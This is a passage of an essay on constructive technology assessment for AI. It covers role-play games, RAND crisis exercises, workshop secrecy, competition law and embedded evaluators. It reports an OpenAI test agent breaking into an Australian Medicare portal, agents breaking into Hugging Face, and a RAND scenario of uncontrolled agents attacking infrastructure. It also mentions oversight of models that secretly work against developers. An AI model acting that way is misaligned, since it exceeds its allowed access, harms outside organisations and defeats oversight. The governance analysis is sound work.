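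### Why act instead of discuss

Discussion brings out people's reasons, while role-play shows what they do when time is short, information is missing and another team may get ahead. For example, a developer might say in a discussion that her company would warn competitors about a dangerous flaw, then keep quiet in a game because a competitor is about to overtake her team. Participants can then ask whether her statement or her action is closer to what her company would do. The game alone cannot settle this, since she may have kept quiet only because nothing real was at stake.

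The best evidence for role-play comes from forecasting research, which *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) reviews before presenting its own game about AI. In tests by Green, Graefe and Armstrong, both experts and novices were bad at forecasting what the parties to a conflict would decide, even when they tried to imagine themselves in the parties' positions. People who took on the parties' roles and interacted came much closer to the real decisions, probably because one person cannot easily work out how several parties with different aims will respond to each other.

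The researchers could score those forecasts against what the real parties had decided, but nobody can yet score a game about the next ten years of AI. A long series of inventions and reactions is also harder to predict than a single decision in a dispute.

According to Avin and colleagues, role-play is suitable when the outcome depends on the decisions of several parties who are in conflict and may not know all their options. Large organisations may also have to work together, and large changes should be likely, since forecasters can estimate small ones from past cases. A company deciding whether to release a model before its rival does faces all these conditions, but one deciding how its medical software should display a warning faces few of them and would learn more by talking to nurses.

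Roles also change how people read the facts. In one experiment that Avin and colleagues cite, people made different forecasts from the same data depending on the role they played. In another, players interpreted their briefing to suit their role. An organiser can use this effect to show a developer how a problem looks to a regulator. But it also means whoever writes the role descriptions influences the results.

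### How Intelligence Rising works

Avin and colleagues spent two years developing the game that became Intelligence Rising, at more than 30 events with 3 to 70 participants each. At first it had few rules. Players freely chose their roles and actions over four to eight turns, each representing one or two years, and a facilitator decided what happened. In one game, three people played the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. By 2035 their world had a universal basic income and an unemployment rate of 17.1%, and China was preparing to build a small city on Mars. Despite its precision, the unemployment figure came from the facilitator's decisions about the effects of the players' actions, not from an economic model.

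Such free games were hard to compare, so the designers wrote a more structured version for eight players in four teams. Two teams were the governments of the United States and China, each with a president and a defence minister. The other two were the technology companies Alphabet and Tencent, each with a chief executive and a head of its AI laboratory. Later versions have included other developers, such as Microsoft and Baidu. The main rules are as follows:

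- The teams negotiate, then all choose their moves at the same time, without knowing what the others have chosen.
- Each team takes two policy actions a turn, such as regulating a product, lobbying a government or recruiting a rival's staff.
- Each team has a limited supply of AI "talent", which it divides between research on new technologies and the development of products. Every unit of talent gives a project one die to roll, and the dice decide whether the project succeeds.
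- A technology tree shows which technologies a team has to master before it can start on more advanced ones.
- Teams can make moves openly or in secret.
- The facilitator decides how the policy actions turn out and announces the new state of the world.

A measure called "world chaos" tracks global instability. It can rise, for instance, if excitement about AI distracts governments from climate change or inequality.

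The designers limited talent because they wanted to explore competition and thought that tension would make players more creative. In the earlier, free games, they also asked players, as a rule of thumb, to make one action in ten something they thought had only a 10% chance of happening. This helps people explore surprising futures, but it means that the share of games in which an event occurs is not an estimate of its probability.

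### One turn of the game

The following invented turn involves one American and one Chinese company. In the negotiations, the American company promises its government to test its next model thoroughly and asks for no new rules in return. The two governments discuss exchanging the results of safety tests. The teams then write down their moves. To keep the example short, only the companies do research, and each has five dice.

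| Team | Open policy action | Secret policy action | Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government | Offers to exchange test results | Starts a military AI project | None |
| Chinese government | Accepts the exchange | Spies on the American company | None |
| American company | Publishes its promise to test | Tries to hire the Chinese company's best engineers | Five dice on a new technology, none on testing |
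| Chinese company | Launches a cheap assistant | Asks its government for protection from foreign rivals | Three dice on the new technology, two on testing |

If a project succeeds when at least one die shows a six, its chance of success is about 60% with five dice (1 − (5/6)⁵) and about 42% with three (1 − (5/6)³). Keeping its promise by moving two dice to testing would therefore have reduced the American company's chance of success by about 18 percentage points.

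The American company rolls a six and gets the new technology, and the Chinese company does not. The facilitator decides that the exchange of test results begins and that the Chinese government's spies obtain part of the American company's design. The US government notices the intrusion but cannot prove who was behind it. At the start of the next turn, the facilitator tells everyone about the open moves and privately tells each team what that team has discovered. The US government, which still believes that the American company has tested its model, now has to decide whether to keep exchanging results with a government it suspects of theft.

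After the last turn, the facilitator reveals what was hidden, and the players say what surprised them and which of the facilitator's decisions they disagree with. For a CTA organiser, this debrief may be more useful than the game. The players who represented the US government could ask when they should have demanded proof of testing, and the company's players could explain what would have persuaded them to use two dice for testing. If any players work for a developer, they could say whether anyone at their company could really have dropped the tests so easily.

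### Patterns in 43 games

Three facilitators, who also designed the game, looked back on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. AI companies arranged four of these, and at least 39 included some participants with expert knowledge. The data are the facilitators' recollections, and they completed forms for only 17 games.

They remembered several patterns. Teams tended to race each other to more powerful AI, which made the world less stable. Countries struggled to cooperate, although the facilitators thought cooperation was crucial to avoiding a catastrophe. Players often used espionage. The people playing companies stressed safety when they spoke to governments but neglected it in their own decisions.

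These patterns show how players behave under the rules of the game, but they are much weaker evidence of how companies behave, partly because the rules encourage the same conduct. In the game, talent is scarce, the technology tree rewards whoever advances fastest, and the designers included secret moves because they wanted to study secrecy. In the example above, testing uses up dice but a public promise does not. If a real company breaks a promise, customers may sue and employees may resign or talk to journalists. Two people playing a company can also abandon its tests in a minute, whereas the head of a real laboratory has a testing team that would argue with her.

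The game also ends after a few hours. If players know which turn is the last, they have no reason to protect their reputation on that turn and little reason to trust anyone else on the turn before it. Real companies expect to deal with the same governments and customers for years.

Another problem is that many players know little about AI companies. In the early structured games, Avin and colleagues noticed that most people had some idea of what an American president wants and can do, but not of what a technology company's chief executive or the head of an AI laboratory does. A player who lacks this knowledge probably relies on what she has read about such people. If she has read that companies only pretend to care about safety, she may play one that way, and the game then reproduces the public image of AI companies.

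The facilitators' expectations could also influence the results. Even an honest facilitator who believes that countries seldom cooperate may decide that an agreement in the game collapses, and later remember the collapse as part of a pattern. Avin and colleagues recognised that the outcomes depended heavily on the facilitator's view of the world, and they tried to keep that view accurate by following AI research. Players' objections in the debrief provide another check, but only if someone records them.

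Most of the games included people who knew the subject, and teams still tended to race. This suggests that scarcity, secrecy and a reward for being first can be enough to make people race even when they understand the dangers. To find out whether real developers work under similar conditions, an analyst would have to study their contracts, investors and internal rules.

The designers could get stronger evidence by changing one rule at a time. In half the games, for example, governments could inspect how companies used their dice. The organisers would assign groups to the two versions at random, and an observer who did not know the purpose would count how often companies neglected testing. A difference between the versions would show that inspection affects players. Staff of AI companies could then say which moves their employer might have made.

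### RAND's crisis exercises

RAND, an American research organisation, uses shorter games to help the US government prepare for crises. Its Infinite Potential series deals with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which many people define as AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. Ten to 16 people spend two hours on a scenario set 12 to 18 months in the future. They need no preparation, so RAND can repeat a scenario with many groups.

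*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one scenario, beginning in spring 2025. Participants played senior officials on the committee that advises the president on national security, and the facilitator played the National Security Advisor. The players represented the interests of their positions but did not have to imitate anyone who had held them. In the first of two turns, an unidentified attacker has attacked vehicles, robots, and water and power systems across the country, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. In the second, set one week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are spreading through computer systems worldwide.

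The players' advice depended mainly on whom they blamed for the attack. They regarded an attack by China as an act of war, which would call for military preparations around Taiwan. If AI agents were acting on their own, however, the United States would need China's help to shut down networks quickly, and it could not easily seek that help while making those preparations. The players also looked for steps that would make sense in either case, such as strengthening the defences of power and water systems and isolating data centres the attackers might have entered.

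Smith and colleagues use these discussions to list what the government should find out, build or plan in advance. Because they do not claim to predict a crisis, it matters less that the scenario is invented. Running it with four groups helps separate shared concerns from one group's interests. Every group wanted to know who was responsible and whether more attacks would follow, but only two chose to discuss how the public might react. However, the scenario deliberately withheld the attacker's identity in the first turn, which probably helps explain why attribution seemed so important to all four groups.

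RAND's exercise gives players fewer opponents than Intelligence Rising does. All the players sit on one committee, and RAND has written the second turn beforehand, so nobody responds to the committee's decisions as China or an AI company. The forecasting research that supports role-play is therefore less relevant here, because it tested interactions between people representing different sides. The RAND format is closer to a discussion in which people have official duties and a deadline.

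The choice of participants adds to this limitation. RAND's summary of the four runs lists 50 participants, 17 of them current or former government officials and 33 analysts from RAND and other organisations. The participants noted that most people with AI expertise work in the private sector, and that the government might need partnerships with AI companies to analyse an attack quickly. A developer could have told them how long it would need to recognise its own model in an attack, or whether it could shut down copies running on other people's computers. A later run could have two developers play themselves and let the committee ask them for help.

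Other exercises in the series cover different dangers. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) found that participants' advice depended on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. An organiser who invites developers could ask players about both before the game starts, so that they do not mistake a difference in definitions for a dispute about policy. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports ten exercises with 119 officials, analysts and subject experts, in which an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic.

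### Writing and comparing forecasts

At a scenario-forecasting workshop for people interested in the future of AI, participants wrote stories instead of playing roles. Each story had five stages, running from the present to the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Participants then formed groups of three to read, discuss and revise the stories. The organisers gave them questions such as when they would expect superintelligence if they had seen another person's story come true up to a certain stage, and how likely they would then consider a good future or people losing control. The last session was for free discussion and further revision.

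Such questions can show where people disagree. Suppose one participant expects superintelligence in 2032 and another in 2050. The second reads the first one's story and says she would change her estimate to 2034 if its first two stages happened. They now know they disagree almost entirely about those two stages. If she had stayed at 2050, the disagreement would have been about what comes later. A CTA organiser could ask the same question of a developer and a regulator, who may argue about a rule when they really disagree about what the next model will be able to do.

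Nearly all of the 23 people who completed a feedback form thought the workshop was a good use of their time, and they generally found the writing more valuable than the discussion. This suggests that they were satisfied, but not that their forecasts improved. The organizers of a modified version for another group left out the questions about superintelligence and catastrophe, and added predictions of AI systems' scores on seven tests. Afterwards they thought three tests would have been enough for the time available. Such predictions are easier to check than a story because anyone can look up the scores on the chosen date.

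Writing a scenario in five stages shows whether a person's beliefs about the future fit together, since gaps are difficult to miss. But one writer decides what every company and government does. In a game, other people make those decisions and may not do what the writer expected.

### Theatrical Technology Assessment

In *Theatrical Technology Assessment*, Visscher (2020) combined role-play with a CTA workshop for engineering students at the University of Twente. The students tended to think like enactors and planned to overcome public concerns with lobbying and better explanations. Visscher wanted them to experience how other parties react, and borrowed the rule from improvised theatre that players accept what the others do as real and build on it.

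The exercise takes an hour and three-quarters and involves two groups of students. The first group, which has already studied a technology for three months, chooses the stakeholders, writes the role descriptions and later watches the play. Its members spend half an hour preparing and rehearsing with the second group, the players, and privately tell each player what makes their stakeholder enthusiastic or stubborn. The players then hold a 20-minute CTA workshop moderated by a teacher, and everybody discusses it for ten minutes.

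During a 15-minute break, the observers and teachers change the situation. They may move it ten years ahead or announce that a trial has failed. When the players return, the moderator tells them that the minister wants a joint plan in 15 minutes, and leaves the table. A final discussion takes another 15 minutes.

Visscher tried this five times in May 2019, each time with a different energy technology. In a session on roads that generate electricity from passing traffic, all the players enthusiastically joined a trial. After the time jump, they learned that the results were disappointing, and most abandoned the technology at once. One player was struck by how radically her opinion had changed. The group that had studied the roads decided to allow more time for trials and recommend more modest promises. In a session on electricity grids managed by AI, players suggested protecting households'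 privacy by collecting data for each block instead of each home and having the government own the data.

Players also learned from uncomfortable roles. A student who played a minister felt uneasy about deciding when so much was uncertain, but realised that if he waited he would be too late, which is Collingridge's dilemma. Another student, who played a local resident, was frustrated by how little influence she had on the decision. A developer who played a resident for twenty minutes might remember that frustration longer than a lecture on public participation.

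The players often lacked technical knowledge. In the first session, those playing scientists made up answers, and the observers thought this made the discussion less realistic. Visscher then added "whisperers", observers who could supply facts when players asked for them. This disrupted the play a few times, and the play stopped when one whisperer began to address the whole table. Some observers complained that a player had been "wrong" and would have reacted differently with all the facts. Visscher noticed that these observers identified with the technology's developers. Other students replied that real stakeholders also act on values, trust and power.

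The pilot had no comparison group, so it cannot show how much the role-play improved the students' work. Some final reports still relied on persuading the public, although the role-plays had dealt with that problem. The observers found some of the players' behaviour implausible, especially in a session on solar power stations in space.

Visscher suggests that the method could help local officials, new entrepreneurs and campaign groups, but that other methods may suit leading experts and large companies better. The observers' part would still be worth trying with AI developers. A product team could describe its model, write down how it expects a regulator, a customer and a union to react, and then watch outsiders play those roles. The team could then ask the real stakeholders about any differences between its predictions and the role-play.

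### Exercises that developers' staff attended

AI companies arranged four games of Intelligence Rising, which are the clearest examples of companies using such an exercise. Some participants and organisers of the scenario-forecasting workshop worked in industry, though they said they used no proprietary information. Developers' staff also attended the 2026 Ashby Workshops, but may not have taken part in the simulated negotiation there.

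Reports on other exercises often describe participants too broadly to settle the question. Girven, a member of the RAND team, counts 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, with policymakers, researchers, technologists and "industry leaders" among the players. They played for more than 1,400 hours in total, which works out to about 13 people per two-hour run. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* mentions hundreds of simulations and also lists industry leaders, a term that could cover the head of a frontier AI company, a chip manufacturer or a bank. *AI National Security Scenarios* is based on a full-day exercise that the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, held with the Canadian government in spring 2025. The participants came from government, academia and business.

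*Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026), a more recent RAND study, uses interviews and observations from five tabletop exercises to examine how business and civil society could reduce the risks of AI when governments are too slow. Developers know things about this that other players can only guess. A game could help answer the question if the people in charge of a model's release had to respond to a union or a hospital, each played by someone who works there.

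An organiser could have developers play twice, first as their own company and then as a regulator or customer. In the first round, the other players would see which moves the developers consider realistic. In the second, the developers would have to act on a company's promises without being able to check them. The published account should state how many players came from frontier developers and which roles they took, even if it leaves out their names. Otherwise, readers cannot tell whether a company's move in the game came from someone who has made such decisions or only read about them.

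## What secrecy and competition keep out of the discussion

At the end of a game of Intelligence Rising, the facilitator reveals the teams' secret moves, but nobody reveals the companies' secrets after a workshop with real AI developers. A developer's employee may know something that would change the whole discussion but be unable to mention it because of an employment contract or because a competitor is in the room. They may also say things mainly to impress investors or reassure regulators. Organisers have several ways around these limits, but each addresses only some of them.

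### What developers may not say

A frontier AI company treats most details of how it trains a model as trade secrets. The law protects a trade secret only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. An engineer who explained a training method to a hospital and a union could therefore weaken that protection and inform competitors. Employment contracts also bind staff to secrecy. Companies keep quiet for security reasons too, since an attacker could use a description of how a model's safeguards fail.

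In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees who had worked on safety, saying that they had broken its rules on access to sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whichever account is right, employees who are unsure what they may say have good reason to be very cautious, so a workshop may also lose information that the company would have allowed them to share.

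The companies have a reasonable case for confidentiality. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information about the company's safety work could help malicious actors, and that details of training and computing power are commercially sensitive. A company that published its methods would be paying for research that its competitors could use for free. Some confidential information, such as customers' data, also belongs to other people.

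Some outside evidence supports these arguments. METR (2025), a non-profit organisation that evaluates frontier models, compared the full version of an Anthropic risk report with the public one and found the redactions justified on balance. That is one report by one company, but few other outsiders have been able to make the comparison. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers a later report. Its reviewers read five passages missing from the public version and a draft of an internal review, and received answers to more than two dozen questions. A company can evidently tell one trusted outsider much that it would not say in front of its competitors.

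### Models that stay inside the company

A company may also keep a whole model to itself. Field and colleagues asked 25 interviewees whether companies would release AI systems that could significantly speed up AI research. According to the abstract, 17 of them expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. The results section gives a different breakdown. Of the 20 participants who answered clearly, half expected companies to keep such models internal, 20% expected public release, and six gave mixed answers. Three of those six thought it would depend on the company.

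The study does not explain the difference between its abstract and its results. The abstract's claim is looser, because someone could agree with it and still expect companies to sell weaker versions of their best models. The results come closer to measuring a clear prediction, although Claude sorted the answers. Participants generally meant that companies would withhold a model from the public and customers, but not necessarily from government agencies.

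Competitive advantage was the most common reason for expecting secrecy, appearing in 12 transcripts. A company that sells a tool for AI research speeds up its competitors as well as itself. Another reason, in 10 transcripts, was limited computing power, which a company has to divide between customers and its own research. One former company researcher suggested that $100,000 of computing might be worth $1 million in researchers' salaries. Six transcripts included the concern that others would misuse or copy a released model, for example by training a cheaper model on its answers.

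Financial pressure to release also appeared in ten transcripts. A start-up founder pointed out that companies have to keep raising billions of dollars, so they need to show investors growing revenue. Participants in seven interviews expected governments to step in, and one imagined the FBI raiding a company that kept such a system to itself. Others mentioned companies with a culture of openness (six transcripts), the value that specialists in other fields could get from the models (four), and leaks through departing staff or spies (three). These counts measure how many people thought of a reason, not how much weight they gave it.

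A company can satisfy both pressures by selling a weaker model and using the strongest one itself. This would make a workshop awkward, because a hospital would describe its experience with the weaker model while the developer was thinking about one that nobody outside the company had seen. But keeping a model internal temporarily can also serve the public. OpenAI reported that it spent six months on safety research and other preparation before releasing GPT-4.

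### The Medicare portal breach

On 18 June 2026, US time, an OpenAI agent was searching for information on Australian spending on medicines during an internal test. After failing to reach non-public data at one government institute, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, which the agency Services Australia runs. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models. It read parts of internal files and created a small test file on the server, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records.

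| Date in Australia, 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | 88 |
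| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |

For much of the first 54 days, OpenAI probably did not know what its agent had done. It found the breach while reviewing billions of past test and training runs. It then knew for at least 29 days before telling the agency, and used that time for "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later told a parliamentary inquiry that it would have been better to give notice with partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed Australia might never have discovered the breach without the company's email.

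The government caused the last nine days of delay. OpenAI had written to a public tip-off address that staff checked once a day, and the news then moved slowly between offices. Services Australia also wanted secrecy. Its head of information security planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement. This timeline is public because a senator asked for the correspondence and the government released almost 100 pages of it.

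If someone had held a workshop on AI agents and public services at the end of August with people from OpenAI and Services Australia, the agency's staff would not have known there was anything to ask about. OpenAI's representative might have known but been unable to say so, or might not have heard, since security teams do not tell every colleague about an open investigation. An organiser cannot ask about an undisclosed incident, but can ask each company how quickly it would warn an outsider whose systems its agent had entered, whom it would contact, and what it would want to establish first. The company can answer without revealing an incident, and the agency can point out problems with the plan, such as a contact inbox that nobody reads at night.

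### Statements made for effect

Confidentiality keeps some information out of a workshop, and participants may also misread statements that developers make for effect. A promise is easy to make and can attract money and recruits, discourage a competitor, or persuade a regulator to wait. But some of Field's interviewees thought that the habit of boasting would make it hard to keep a powerful system secret, so statements made for effect can also reveal secrets.

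In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. People were worried at the time about OpenAI's agents, which had broken into the computers of Hugging Face, another AI company, in July. The programme OpenAI announced in November offered narrower access. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes one researcher complaining that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Korbak called Altman's promise "just an awkward overpromise".

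OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen such arrangements, for which no standards exist yet. Altman may have meant what he said and then met objections from his lawyers or security staff. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, notes that OpenAI linked the programme to the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that leading AI companies signed in September, and did not mention Altman's pledge. He still welcomes the programme and hopes it will lead to the access Altman described.

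Altman's words still gave critics a standard by which to judge the November terms. Van Lente saw promises turn into requirements in the same way in other technologies. An organiser can speed this up by asking what a promise would look like as a contract. "Employee-like access" then becomes a series of questions about which systems an evaluator can open, which employees may talk to her, and who can end the arrangement. If a company's representative cannot answer them, the other participants learn how far the company has got in working out what it promised.

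### What rivals may not agree on

Competition law forbids companies to agree not to compete. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and European Union law contains a similar ban. These bans also cover unwritten agreements. Even competitors who only tell each other about future prices or release dates risk breaking the law, because each can then adjust its plans to the other's.

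Alder and Birch, the imaginary developers, would both like to give outside testers eight weeks with each new model. Either can decide to do this alone. If their representatives agree on it at a workshop, hospitals will get new models later and will no longer benefit from the two companies' rivalry over speed. A court might accept that the testing makes the models better, but a safety motive is not enough by itself to justify the agreement. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected a professional society's ban on competitive bidding by engineers, although the society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous work.

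There are good reasons to be suspicious of technical meetings between competitors. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for using such meetings with Daimler to avoid competing on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. AI developers who met to raise a safety standard could likewise settle on a low one.

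No competition authority seems to have publicly challenged a safety agreement between frontier developers, so the evidence from AI is indirect. Amodei called embedded evaluators "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments", by which he meant promises to slow down. Anthropic was able to commit to evaluators on its own. But a company would want its competitors to match a promise to slow down, and competition authorities look for agreements to release better products more slowly. Anthropic may have had other reasons to act alone, so its pledge does not show that it was worried about competition law.

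Competitors can usually still discuss published research and testing methods, and in the United States they have wide freedom to lobby the government together. A workshop organiser would normally circulate an agenda, invite a competition lawyer, and keep prices, customers, salaries and release dates out of the discussion. These precautions make it easier to discuss what governments should do than the companies' own plans. A regulator could help by attending and, if the case for eight weeks of testing is good, by making the testing compulsory. Alder and Birch would then be obeying a rule instead of making an agreement. A company that does not want to slow down can also use competition law as an excuse, so the organiser should ask whether it has sought advice on the specific proposal.

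### Anonymity and non-attribution

Anonymity can help employees contradict their employer, as it may have done in Field's interviews. But workshop participants can see who is speaking, so the organiser has to collect anonymous answers beforehand or let people type them in, as van Merkerk did. A developer could then admit to doubting the company's official forecast, but would still have to keep its trade secrets. The other participants also cannot tell whether an anonymous answer comes from someone who has seen the company's plans or someone repeating a rumour.

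Non-attribution rules, like those at the Ashby Workshops and the Partnership on AI meeting, have the clearest record of use with frontier developers. They protect speakers from journalists and investors, but competitors in the room still hear what is said. The rules can also make promises easier to break, because nobody can hold a company to statements that the published account does not attribute to it. The organiser could ask each company to end the day with one statement it is willing to sign.

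### Separate sessions and pooled answers

An organiser can keep competitors apart by holding a separate session for each company. Alder could show a hospital and a patients' group its plans for the next model under a confidentiality agreement, much as DuPont let the Environmental Defense Fund see its production processes. The participants could then discuss in detail choices that are still open. But they could not find out how Alder and Birch react to each other, which is the main question if the companies are racing. The analyst would also know both companies' plans, and could break competition law by passing one company's plans to the other, even with good intentions.

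An independent person can pool some of the companies' separate answers by asking every company the same question and publishing only the total or the average. Suppose five companies report how many weeks they used their latest model internally before releasing it, and the average is ten. Outsiders learn something useful that no company would have announced. But a company that reported four weeks can work out that the others averaged 11.5, since (50 − 4) ÷ 4 = 11.5. With only two companies, each could calculate the other's answer exactly.

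Until 2023, American competition authorities had guidance for health care, also used by other industries, that treated certain surveys as safe. A third party had to run the survey, the data had to be more than three months old, and at least five companies had to contribute, with none counting for more than a quarter of the result. The authorities have withdrawn the guidance, but its conditions still show how difficult it would be to pool frontier developers' answers. Field and colleagues counted five such companies, so a single refusal would have left the survey below the minimum, and an answer about AI may be out of date after three months. Pooling also works better for numbers than for reasons, and nobody seems to have published pooled answers from frontier developers about their internal use of models.

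### Exchanging response plans

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, proposes that organisations tell each other in advance what they would do in a crisis. AI developers, cloud providers, operators of power and water systems, and government agencies would each file plans with a public authority, stating what would trigger a response, what they would do, and what money or staff they have set aside. The authority would look for gaps between the plans. It could publish the scenarios but show the plans only to organisations that need them.

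Such an exchange suits a CTA workshop because it resembles van Merkerk's comparison of what parties expect of each other, but covers responses to an emergency instead of future roles. In the Medicare case, OpenAI might have planned to investigate and then write to the public address, while the agency might have expected a telephone call within a day. Comparing the two would have revealed the difference before the breach. The companies could take part without revealing how they train their models or what those models can do.

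Mengesha expects companies to resist giving up room for manoeuvre, because keeping their intentions vague strengthens their position with regulators and competitors. A company might also file an impressive plan that it has neither the staff nor the will to carry out. He suggests making companies deposit money that they would lose if they failed to act, and testing their plans in regular tabletop exercises. A workshop could run such an exercise by giving a company a scenario and asking it to name the people who would respond.

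Competition law could also restrict such plans. Mengesha suggests that groups of AI laboratories could begin the exchange, but he does not discuss whether the law would allow it. A plan to warn the victims of a breach should raise few legal problems. A plan such as "We will delay our release if Birch delays its own" is closer to an offer, and filing it with a public authority would not necessarily make it lawful. No registry of the kind he proposes is operating yet.

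### Disclosure laws and whistleblowers

A legal duty to report incidents gives a workshop facts that companies might not volunteer. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, generally within 15 days. The largest developers must also send the state summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. But the definition of a critical incident mainly covers death, injury and catastrophic risk, so a breach like the one in Australia might not count. The law also lets companies redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what they publish, and it exempts incident reports from public-records requests.

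Australia is considering mandatory reporting of cybersecurity incidents that involve AI, and OpenAI told the inquiry that it would welcome this. The government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. Until then, the best sources for a workshop organiser may be the organisations that OpenAI has warned. The company has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents, and some are public bodies that must answer legislators' questions. Their files could give a scenario writer more detail than OpenAI's own announcement.

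Whistleblower laws would probably not protect an employee who reveals a serious danger at a workshop. The Californian law, for example, covers certain employees who report such a danger to the authorities or to people inside the company with the power to investigate it. The organiser should explain this at the start and tell employees where they can report such concerns, instead of encouraging them to take a risk they may not understand.

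Lawsuits can also make documents public, though slowly. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. While such a case is open, the company's lawyers are likely to be even more careful about what employees say at meetings.

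### Embedded evaluators

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this misses dangers that arise during training and internal use, as well as weaknesses in how a company monitors its models. An embedded evaluator works inside the company and can examine all of these. Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that it had begun giving METR this access. OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers four organisations.

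| Evaluator | Company | What it examines | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Six people with roughly an employee's access; the company cannot veto publication |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects the staff they may speak to |
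| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the company's largest run of training by trial and reward, and its monitoring of models | A narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | OpenAI | The company's own tests of whether models behave as intended | Six weeks on site; OpenAI approves the models, documents and researchers |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers but will also publish findings |

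Anthropic's terms are more generous. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, the company can demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can object publicly if it finds the redactions excessive. Customer data, legal advice and model design are normally off limits. Anthropic worries that the design could leak, since evaluators may also work for other companies. METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects therefore cannot see what the embedded team sees. An organiser who holds separate sessions for competing companies could take the same precaution.

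OpenAI keeps more control. It can withhold information from Apollo because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. But OpenAI is not allowed to request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so readers can at least learn when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

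Critics still doubt that the evaluators are independent. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has. Anthropic also pays the consultancy Accenture to act as an evaluator, although the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. These objections count more against relying on evaluators as regulators than against using them as a source of information, because an evaluator with no power to stop a release can still report that a company's claim was false.

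Access also does not guarantee understanding. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days at OpenAI and so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a person's. Evaluators may need to keep their tests secret too, since a company that knows a test in advance could train its model to pass it. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) explores whether cryptography and special hardware could protect both sides.

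An embedded evaluator could be a valuable guest at a CTA workshop. If a developer said that the company would notice a misbehaving agent within hours, the evaluator could say whether the evidence supports this, or that she was unable to check. Because of rules like Apollo's, the organiser would have to agree on the list of claims with the company beforehand. None of the assessments at OpenAI covers what a hospital or a union is most likely to ask, such as who will check a model's summaries of patients' records or how long the company will support the version the hospital has bought. Participants would still have to ask the developer those questions.

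## Planning for a technology whose course is uncertain and fast

Even a developer free to answer every question would not know what the company's models will be able to do in two years, or how people will use them. Workshop scenarios have to account for both uncertainties, and they can go out of date while the organiser is still preparing the meeting.

### Whether anyone can anticipate a technology's effects

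Some scholars think this uncertainty makes technology assessment pointless. Arie Rip attributes the view to the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg, who argued at an OECD workshop in Tokyo in 2000 that nobody can predict a technology's impacts and that people should stop trying to assess them in advance. The laser was one of his good examples. Lawyers at Bell Labs at first saw no reason to patent it, because light had never been important in telephone communication, but lasers later carried most long-distance calls through glass fibres.

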